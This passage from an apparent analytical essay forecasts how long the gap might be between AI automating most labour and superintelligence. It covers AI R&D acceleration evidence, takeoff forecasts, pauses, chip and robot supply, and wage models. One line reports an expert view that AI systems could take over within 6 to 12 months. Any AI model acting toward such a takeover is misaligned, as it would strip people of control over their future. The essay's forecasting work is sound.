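Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. This method suits AI research better than biology, so AI might become superhuman at AI research years before it becomes superhuman at everything else, which would lengthen the window.

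Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do 5% of the work and could not do it any faster, progress could never be more than 20 times as fast as before, however fast the machines were. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Davidson and colleagues in which software and hardware research together can in principle still take off if automation advances fast enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

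The last factor that could slow progress is training time, since large training runs can take three months or more. At r = 1.9 the tenth doubling takes six days, which is impossible if it requires a new run of that length. If every doubling took at least three months, the ten doublings would take about 31 months at r = 1.9 and 32 months at r = 1.2, so r would hardly matter. Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training would shorten the runs themselves. With a minimum of one month per doubling, the ten doublings would take less than 17 months at r = 1.9. A window of only a few months therefore requires AI researchers to make most of their progress without long training runs.

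### Is the loop already running?

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues study whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. A software intelligence explosion requires such acceleration. Chan and colleagues, drawing on that analysis, say the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough, though the gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

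The most detailed evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

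The figure of two is much less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster by comparison. Benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

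Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see progress as a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The newer unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

People still direct Anthropic's research and use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence. But even if the true figure were only 4 or 5 times, it would far exceed the speed-up in the company's progress. Such a gap would be expected if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips and experiments, and it suggests that some bottlenecks are already slowing progress.

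METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though according to Infobae it changed its view of the possible obstacles several times and has little confidence in this conclusion. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

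This evidence suggests that AI could automate its own research sooner than most forecasters expected, though none of it measures r after full automation. If ASI also came sooner, a window for all labour would become less likely.

### What forecasters expect

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) was an early attempt to model a whole takeoff. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and that superhuman AI would follow within another year.

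The model uses "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson guessed how much more of it AI would need to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, then calculated how quickly companies would reach that level as AI took over more of the research on software and chips. For example, if they needed 10,000 times as much and effective compute grew twentyfold a year, they would get there in about three years.

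According to the AI Futures Project, the model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's settings. Computing power and software have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but later models use the same basic loop.

The AI Futures Project's own model, published in December 2025, puts more emphasis on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. After AI has automated coding, progress depends on how quickly its taste improves and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last, even without more chips. In other runs, this acceleration fades, and reaching ASI requires more computing power.

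Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, used the model to estimate the time from Automated Coder to ASI, then adjusted the results by judgement.

| Time from Automated Coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He made the larger adjustment to the three-year figure because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. These take effect more slowly than better software, but they could get AI to superintelligence within three years even if the software loop alone could not. He still put the chance of a passage longer than three years at 40%.

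The group then moved its dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. The large revision came in November, five days after METR's report, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed AI development on purpose. It gave probabilities of between 35% and 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

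Lifland and colleagues start from METR's two estimates. They attribute to AI a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is 80% of a doubling in pace on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a chance of under 4% for such a speed-up by November. They stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

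They then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date of SAR |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's benefit to research per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
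| Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from a single company and several of them use METR's report. The earliest date is also the least robust, because it relies on the small and unusual minority of model runs that match the observed speed-up, which was very unlikely under the model. The date becomes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned that there might be errors, and could not determine why their model had been wrong.

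On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. He reports that even Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

These forecasts disagree by a year or two about when AI research becomes fully automated. They give less information about how long superintelligence would take after that. A simple model of Davidson's, which Lifland and colleagues also use, predicts superintelligence about a year later, but only if AI software improvements can keep driving further improvements.

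### Why none of these intervals is the window

None of the intervals in these forecasts starts at the 90% point.

| Interval | How it differs from the window |
| --- | --- |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | It starts too early and ends before superintelligence |
| Automated Coder to ASI | It starts when AI can do one company's coding |
| SAR to ASI, as in the worked example | It starts when AI can do AI research, which could be before or after the 90% point |
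| TED-AI to ASI | It starts when AI matches top experts, which is too late for desk work and probably too early for all labour |

The forecasts do limit how long the window is likely to last. Machines will almost certainly be able to do an AI company's coding before they can do 90% of all labour, so the window should be shorter than the time from Automated Coder to ASI. On Lifland's December 2025 figures, the chance of a window longer than one year is therefore at most 70%, and the chance of one longer than three years at most 40%. The true chances are lower, perhaps much lower, because the necessary robots may come years after the first Automated Coder.

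Davidson's estimates allow a rough calculation for cognitive work alone. If the share of tasks AI can do rises evenly from 20% to 100% over three years, it passes 90% about four and a half months before the end. If superhuman AI then takes up to another year, the window lasts at most about 16 or 17 months, so on his figures the takeoff could be gradual or sudden. The last tasks may well be the hardest, and if the final 10% took a year instead, the window could last up to two years.

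The November revision makes a long window for desk work less likely. Most office jobs don't require a top expert, so the 90% point for cognitive work should come before TED-AI. But if AI takes only a few months to go from automating its own research to matching top experts at everything, that point wouldn't come much earlier. Most of the window would then have to fall between TED-AI and ASI, and its length would depend on r and the brakes.

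### How a pause would change the window

A pause changes the length of the window only if it delays one end more than the other. In a hypothetical case, governments impose a three-year halt in January 2028. Without the halt, ASI would have arrived in January 2031, and robots would have been good enough for the 90% point a year later.

| What stops | 90% point | First ASI | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
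| Nothing | January 2032 | January 2031 | −1 year |
| All progress in AI and robotics, and all deployment | January 2035 | January 2034 | −1 year |
| Work on more capable AI only | January 2032 | January 2034 | 2 years |
| Work on more capable AI only, but robots turn out to need better AI than exists in 2028 | January 2034 | January 2034 | None |

Halting everything delays both ASI and the point when 90% of all labour can be automated by three years. The window stays the same length, but people have three more years to prepare. Halting only frontier development creates a two-year window where there would have been none, because companies keep building robots and finding uses for existing AI. This works only if existing AI is good enough, or nearly good enough, for 90% of all labour. If governments halted frontier development too early, they could delay the 90% point by almost as much as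 ASI.

This difficulty disappears after the 90% point, because the window has already started and any halt before ASI arrives will lengthen it.

The halt would also have to cover software research. A ban on new chips or very large training runs might slow the feedback loop, but the loop could continue on chips that companies already own. If chip production carried on during the halt, some of the time gained would be lost afterwards. In the worked example, if companies had four times as many chips when the halt ended, the automated workforce would start out four times as large, and the first doubling would take one month instead of four. At r = 1.2, the passage to ASI would shrink from 25 months to about six, so a three-year halt just before it would delay ASI by only about 17 months.

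AI companies could also slow down. The Free Press Journal reports that Tao Lin, whose forecast for late 2027 appeared in the previous section, wants them to cut the pace of their research to about a quarter. At that pace, the 14-month passage at r = 1.9 would take more than four and a half years. The limit would be hardest to keep near the end, when the loop is fastest. Even at the reduced pace, the tenth doubling would take less than four weeks, so a company that broke the limit for a month could cover the last part of the way to ASI before anyone noticed.

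## How quickly would replaceable workers actually be replaced?

The window can open before anyone loses a job. The last manual telephone switchboard jobs disappeared around 1980, about 90 years after automatic switching was invented, even though a monopoly ran the system and could have moved faster. At the speed operators were replaced, a window of two or three years would end with nearly everyone still at work.

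Employers who wanted to replace people with AI would need enough chips and, for physical work, enough robots. They would also have to reorganise their firms, deal with the law and keep their customers, and their staff might resist. The delays from all this overlap, since a firm can reorganise while it waits for chips, so the total delay is closer to the longest one than to their sum. On the capacity reading of the 90% point, the world has enough chips and robots before the window opens, but on the capability reading, waiting for them takes up part of the window.

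### Enough chips

Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI could do with the chips that ran its models in 2025. Those chips were equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and could produce around 19 trillion tokens a day.

Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers is hard. If a token is worth as much as a fragment of human thought, a person produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and OpenAI could match the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These estimates cover only tasks that AI can already do.

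The world has about 42 times as many chips as that. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s in May 2026. At Epoch AI's rate, they could do the work of about 290 million people if nobody used any for training or experiments. OpenAI used about 44% of its chips to run models, and the same share of the world's chips could do the work of nearly 130 million.

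A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again on tasks that models already solve. Twenty million chips running day and night would then do 40 million hours of work every hour, as much as about 170 million people working 40-hour weeks, or 74 million if 44% of the chips were available.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts only 6.8 million "digital employees". It estimates that they could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people, but would be no faster than a person at clicking through ordinary office software. The number of workers a chip can replace therefore depends heavily on what the workers do.

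Milkweed estimates that the world has roughly a billion knowledge workers. To replace 90% of them, the 130 million would have to grow sevenfold. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 15 months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that slower rate, the increase would take about 20 months.

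Growth may be slower than either. According to a Russian summary of Li's estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI expects a slowdown, partly because Nvidia's last change of chip generation brought an unusually large gain. Memory and packaging are also scarce. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025. They therefore can't expand much by taking supplies from other industries.

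In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how much work AI agents could do using the memory that manufacturers expect to ship between 2025 and 2027. Top models could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, or a cheaper model could supply the hours of 8 billion. These figures depend on data centres being built in time and agents running nonstop. If only a fifth of the chips served customers, the range for top models would fall to between 28 and 140 million.

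A system good enough for any desk job may also need far more computing power per hour of work than GPT-5 did. If it needed ten times as much, the wait would be almost two years longer at Emberson's rate of growth, though more efficient software would shorten it.

A shortage of chips could therefore use up most or all of a one-year window if the 90% point came in the next few years. It would matter less if that point came in the 2030s, when there should be many more chips. Employers would bid against each other for computing power. Epoch AI estimated that a coding task that costs $50 to $100 in wages costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, so prices could rise a lot before human workers became cheaper. Employers would probably first replace people whose work is expensive and takes few tokens, such as programmers, while badly paid office workers might keep their jobs longer.

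### Enough robots

Automating physical work requires machines that hardly exist yet. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes present robot production as near zero. The figure depends on what counts as a robot, since factories already use many mechanical arms that can do only one job. The table shows how long production would take to reach a billion robots a year if it doubled every year.

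| Robots built in the first year | Years until production reaches a billion a year |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 1 million | 10 |

If no robots wore out, their number would pass a billion about a year earlier. A robot that works around the clock puts in about four times as many hours as a person, so 250 million might replace a billion workers, which would shorten the wait by another two years. Even on the most favourable row, replacement would still take about seven years.

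Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and it used its output to build more machines. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With the production methods of 2017 and no new technology, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction times. If half of the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy can't grow this fast because new factories would have no one to work in them.

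These rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy, using a simplified version with 71 sectors. In that model, robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years, because investors divert machine tools and materials from everything else. If production reached 20 million robots a year after four years and then doubled annually, it would reach a billion a year after nearly ten years. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

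The incentive to build robots would be very strong. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Running costs and repairs would lengthen the payback period, but they would have to be very large to make the robot a bad investment.

Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, think growth could eventually be much faster. Their paper *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the industrial explosion into three phases: people working under AI direction, then robots and factories that reproduce without people, and finally manufacturing that places individual atoms. They discuss a case for output doubling every week, which would mean a thousandfold increase in ten weeks. Growth this fast probably belongs to the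 later phases, and the last phase depends on technology that nobody has.

The first phase matters more for a short window, because people are still doing the physical work. Binder likewise thinks factories might employ more people during the investment boom. An office worker who lost their job in the first year of the window might well be hired to help build robots.

### Reorganising firms

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even though they compare it to electricity and the industrial revolution. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out their reasons. AI products improve through use in the real world, so each advance can come only after people have adopted the one before. Much of a firm's knowledge is not written down, and firms adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

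Narayanan developed the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the ICML machine-learning conference in Seoul. He distinguishes four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation, in which firms and laws change to suit the technology. Adaptation takes decades, and he thinks it has barely begun even in software engineering. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. They took 40 years to work out that each machine could have its own power supply, which let them rearrange the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired people. He expects AI "drop-in" workers to disappoint in the same way.

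But unlike an electric motor, AI could help redesign the workplace. By the 90% point, it can do most of the work of managers, engineers and consultants, including planning a reorganisation and teaching new systems how a firm operates. Second Thoughts similarly argues that a flexible enough AI could adapt itself to the job, so the job need not change. Binder compares such systems to skilled immigrants, whom firms can usually employ without rebuilding the office. But Seb Krier, who writes about AI policy, has used the same comparison to argue that economies take time to absorb new workers from immigration and trade, and that the process is always uneven.

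Narayanan also doubts that AI will be given everything it can do. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he says that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely. People will keep the work in between, such as deciding what to do next, because nobody knows what might go wrong if they handed that over. If he is right, the 90% point could be a long way off, or employers could pass it and still keep their staff. He limits his argument, and therefore his forecast of decades, to a future without a sudden break in the trend, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. Many people who expect a short window expect such a break.

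New firms could also start with AI workers. They would have no offices to rearrange and no staff to dismiss, and their rivals may have to copy them or close. This is probably the best reason to expect faster change than with electricity, but the change would still take time. If such firms had 1% of a market and doubled their share every six months, they would have 4% after a year and 64% after three.

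In an online discussion, Kokotajlo expected AI research to go from 99% automatable to automated in about a day, unless people deliberately slowed it down. He expected the rest of the economy to take longer because of shortages of chips and robots. A critic called the one-day figure "wildly optimistic". He argued that most countries' laws would make such a change take at least six months, and that the shortest plausible gap between automatable and automated was about ten years, give or take five, which would still be far faster than the industrial and information revolutions. For example, he said, solicitors handling property sales still employ people to check identities and read documents, although existing software could do most of this work. Another participant replied that AI would already be doing much of the research by the time 99% of it was automatable, so the last step would be small.

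Much of this dispute disappears once we separate replacing labour from dismissing workers. An AI company could hand its research to AI and keep paying its researchers for another six months. Employment law would then delay their unemployment but not the effect on AI progress. The company owns the chips, needs no licence and has no outside client to persuade, so the handover could plausibly take a few weeks. A day seems too short, because the company would want to check that the results were good. The critic's ten years are more plausible for solicitors, who need clients to trust them and are liable if they miss a problem with a property.

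### Law, customers and resistance

Laws and liability could protect some jobs for longer than any shortage of machines would. Second Thoughts gives the example of a tool meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After an experience like that, a hospital would want years of evidence before it let AI make decisions alone.

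Binder replies that regulation can delay automation but hardly stop it, because any state or country that permits robots will become much richer than its neighbours. This argument is convincing for factories, which can move across a border and export what they make, but much less so for hospitals, schools and courts, which have to be where their users are and follow local rules.

Some customers will also pay more to deal with a person. An article in the newsletter Slow Boring argues that a robot can't replace a footballer like Lionel Messi, but that most people aren't stars at anything and half of them are below average at their jobs. Mowshowitz, in *When Will They Take Our Jobs?*, expects demand for human company and service to last for a while but not to provide anything near full employment. Customers would also need incomes to pay for it. This preference will probably save some occupations,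 such as childcare and live music, without slowing the replacement of accountants.

Workers can resist by striking, voting or being unhelpful, and the managers who would have to replace them may be worried about their own jobs. Firms often avoid the conflict by not filling vacancies. If a tenth of the staff left each year and the firm hired nobody, about half would remain after six and a half years. If a fifth left each year, reaching half would take just over three years. Replacing workers this way would be slow and quiet, and would do the most harm to people looking for their first job.

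### What has happened so far

The evidence to late 2026 shows how employers treat a technology that can already do part of many jobs, but not how they would behave at the 90% point, because AI cannot yet replace most workers.

In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the broadest series, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). If the odds that a firm uses AI kept rising at that rate, 90% of firms would use it after about nine years. But the survey doesn't measure how much labour AI has replaced, because a firm that drafts a few emails with AI counts the same as one that has automated its accounts. The slow rise may also reflect how useful AI was to small firms in 2026 more than how quickly they would adopt a system that could do almost everything.

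Surveys of workers have the same weakness. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. In a more recent Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed adults, one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. That work may have taken an hour a month or filled a whole position, and the colleague may have moved on to other work.

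In the August 2026 update of Stanford's "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. We would expect this if firms were cutting job openings before cutting staff. It is weaker evidence that AI is the reason, because exposed occupations may also differ from others in where they are, how the pandemic affected them and how easily people can do them from home, as the economist Jed Kolko points out in an interview with EconoFact (2026).

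Even if AI caused the whole gap, the study would not show what happens at the 90% point. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer today can still look for a job in sales or nursing. Once machines can do most other jobs too, switching occupations will help much less.

Software offers the clearest evidence that faster work need not mean much more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If releases lag because people still have to review and test the code, a system that could also do the reviewing would close much of the gap between coding activity and releases. Downloads would be harder to raise, because users have limited time and may not want more software. Firms facing limited demand might use AI to employ fewer people instead of producing more.

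Some uses of AI spread very quickly. Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that purchases by AI agents had grown 80-fold in three months, though from a tiny base. A shopper can let an agent buy something without reorganising a company or seeking a regulator's approval, so this growth better indicates how fast new AI-run businesses might find customers than how fast a bank would replace its clerks.

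The heads of AI companies have begun making less dramatic predictions about jobs. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, noted in June 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Amodei now spoke of AI replacing large parts of jobs instead of whole ones. These remarks fit the data for 2026, but both men were describing systems well short of the 90% point.

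### Would a year be long enough?

A year would probably be too short for employers to replace most workers, but long enough for the job losses to be noticeable. If employers eliminated 5% of all jobs in that year and none of the people who lost them found other work, unemployment would rise by about five percentage points, as in a severe recession. Even then, people would still hold 17 of every 18 jobs that machines could do.

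Most of the job losses would be in desk work, especially at AI companies, in software and at new firms. Few physical workers would be replaced, because there would not be enough robots. Some replacement would have happened before the window opened, since AI would have been able to do 50% and then 70% of the work before it reached 90%. How much would depend on whether that progress took months or years.

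People might also misread rising unemployment. Krier expects a period of 10 to 20 years, starting about now, in which people and AI both contribute to most work. Mowshowitz thinks unemployment would rise steadily in the second half of that period, and that it would be hard to tell workers between jobs from workers who would never be needed again. If superintelligence came only a year after most labour could be automated, official statistics might show a bad labour market only a few months before it arrived, and economists would still be arguing about the cause.

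By the end of a five-year window, chips would no longer be the main obstacle, new firms would have had time to take over whole markets, and most desk work outside protected professions could be gone. Even then, at the rates of robot production above, most builders, cleaners and nurses would still be at work.

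## What would happen to wages, incomes and growth?

A worker can keep a job until superintelligence arrives and still lose income, because an employer with a cheap alternative has less reason to pay well. Wages could also rise, since people who do the remaining tasks that machines can't do may become very valuable. The outcome depends mostly on whether the supply of machines grows as fast as the range of tasks they can do.

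### A race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In this model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The economy needs every task, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

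Automation raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds displaced workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers the value of each worker's labour. At first the gain in output is larger, so wages rise. Later, so few human tasks are left that the crowding outweighs the gain and wages fall, unless people have built many more machines in the meantime.

Korinek and Suh measure capital so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, a worker earns more than a unit of capital only while

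capital per worker > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ).

At 80% automation, this requires more than 4 units of capital per worker, and at 95% it requires more than 19. With less capital, some people go back to doing the same tasks as the machines, and every worker earns only what a unit of capital earns, which is the lowest possible wage in the model.

Wages can fall to the floor quickly, with almost no warning for workers who judge by their pay. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%.

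In Korinek and Suh's starting values, machines do 61% of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. If machines could also do 90% of what people do now, they could do 96% of all tasks. By a rough calculation, capital per worker would then have to be more than five times as large to keep wages above the floor, which is 64% below the starting wage, and about nine times as large to keep wages where they started. If capital doubled every year, roughly as in Binder's fully automated economy, the ninefold increase would take a little over three years.

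If human tasks have no maximum complexity, a few always remain for people, and wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. Korinek and Suh's numbers give the following limits.

| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wages in the long run |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 9% | Rise, and faster automation makes them rise faster |
| 9% to 18% | Rise, but faster automation slows the rise |
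| More than 18% | Fall to the floor and stay there |

If the work left to people shrinks at 18% a year, it halves about every four years. It would shrink about three times as fast if machines went from being able to do half of today's labour to being able to do 90% in three years. Wages would probably be falling towards their floor when most labour became automatable, and would recover only if automation then slowed.

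If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually pass it and wages fall to their floor, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after five. Wages collapse before automation is complete in both cases, and after about three years in the faster one. In another simulation, machines quickly take over most tasks but the rest remain hard to automate. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around year nine, when enough capital has accumulated. This is the closest of their scenarios to a gradual takeoff, but ASI might well arrive before wages recover.

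Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If 10% of income goes to land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years, even if automation is slow and there are always tasks left for humans. Automating research improves the outlook, because better technology raises the wage floor. A government could also hold automation back. In the 20-year scenario, the policy that maximises wage growth starts to restrict automation in year 14. Wages then keep growing, but the country eventually gives up nearly all the output it could have had.

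### The race in one example

Suppose workers produce everything, and machines then take over tasks that account for 90% of spending. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and the remaining ones is 0.5, so when the automated tasks become 10% cheaper relative to the rest, people buy only about 5% more of them and the share of spending on them falls. All the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which increases both the number of workers doing those tasks and their output tenfold.

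Let a be the output of the automated tasks and b the output of the rest, each as a multiple of its starting level. Total output is then

Y = 1 ÷ (0.9/a + 0.1/b).

If competition pays everyone what they add to output, workers receive a share 0.1Y/b of the total. Wages, as a multiple of their starting level, are this share times Y:

w = 0.1Y²/b, which for b = 10 is (10a ÷ (90 + a))².

| Automated output (a) | Total output (Y) | Wages (w) | Labour share |
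| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | 5.3 times | Down 72% | 5% |
| 10 times | 10 times | Unchanged | 10% |
| 100 times | 53 times | Up about 28-fold | 53% |

Wages break even at a tenfold rise in machinery because both kinds of output have then grown in the same proportion, so their relative price is back where it started. This holds at any elasticity. The more work machines take over, the more machinery is needed for wages to break even. The required rise is twentyfold if machines take over 95% of the work and a hundredfold if they take over 99%.

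The elasticity determines how far wages fall before the break-even point. A fivefold rise in automated output cuts wages by 46% at an elasticity of 1 and by 96% at 0.2. After a hundredfold rise, wages are about 8 times their starting level at an elasticity of 1 and 18 times at 0.2.

The 72% fall also depends on nobody being able to return to an automated task. In the fivefold case, people in the remaining jobs earn 28% of the old wage. If they could return to an automated task and produce as much as they used to, they would earn 1.1 times the old wage, because even after a fivefold rise, the task's output is scarce compared with the output of the overcrowded remaining jobs. About 45% of all workers would return, and the wage would settle at its old level.

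In reality, many could not return on the old terms. Their former employers may have scrapped the equipment, or an owner may earn more by using the land and electricity for machines. Much of workers' pay today also depends on the capital they use, which this example leaves out by assuming that workers alone produce everything. Korinek and Suh include capital, so their wage floor is well below the starting wage even though people can go back to automated tasks.

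The most doubtful assumption is that all displaced workers can move into the remaining work. If that work is surgery or plumbing, most office workers would need years of training, and superintelligence might arrive before they finished. The next table keeps the tenfold rise in automated output and changes only how many displaced workers find other work.

| Displaced workers who can move | People in the remaining jobs | Their wages | People with no wage |
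| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | Unchanged | None |
| A third | 40% | 4.7 times the old wage | 60% |
| None | 10% | 28 times the old wage | 90% |

The average wage is higher when fewer people can move, so economists looking only at the average might conclude that workers were doing well. Korinek and Suh find something similar when workers differ in skill. Pay keeps rising for a shrinking group at the top, while workers whose skills machines can match earn no more than capital does.

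The example also assumes that the last person to move is as good at the new work as the first, and that machines never become able to do the remaining tasks. But AI would still be improving during the window, so some people would retrain for jobs that machines could do by the time they qualified.

### Pay tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy after machines become able to do all work, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and hospitality is probably supplementary. As computing power grows, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them, and people alone may do some kinds of supplementary work.

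A person's work is then worth the computing power it saves:

wage ≤ value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker.

People in supplementary jobs earn less than this limit, since otherwise employers would automate those jobs too. Better software doesn't necessarily lower the limit. If all software became four times as efficient, replacing a worker would take a quarter as much computing, but each unit of computing would also produce four times as much, so the limit would stay the same. Workers lose if the computing needed to do their work falls faster than average.

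Wages therefore stay positive but stop rising with output, and the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo uses estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain. He compares the total for everyone alive with the computing power of the economy in the very long run, which could be as much as 10^54 calculations per second. That long-run figure doesn't apply to a window of a few years, but the labour share could become tiny long before computing power came close to it.

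People often cite comparative advantage as a reason to expect that there will always be work for humans. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 1,000 letters in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or answer 20 letters. The AI is better at both, but its advantage is smaller for letters. If an hour of the AI's time costs $50, it answers 20 letters for $1, so hiring the person to answer letters makes sense at up to $1 an hour. If the AI's price falls to $5 an hour, that limit falls to 10 cents.

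Comparative advantage guarantees that hiring a person is worthwhile at some wage, but that wage may not be enough to live on, or to cover the cost of a desk and a supervisor. In the optimistic version of the argument, computing would be so useful elsewhere that nobody would waste it on letters. If an hour of AI time were worth $2,000, the person could earn $40. A chip shortage could support wages this way early in the window, but the high price of computing would encourage companies to build more chips.

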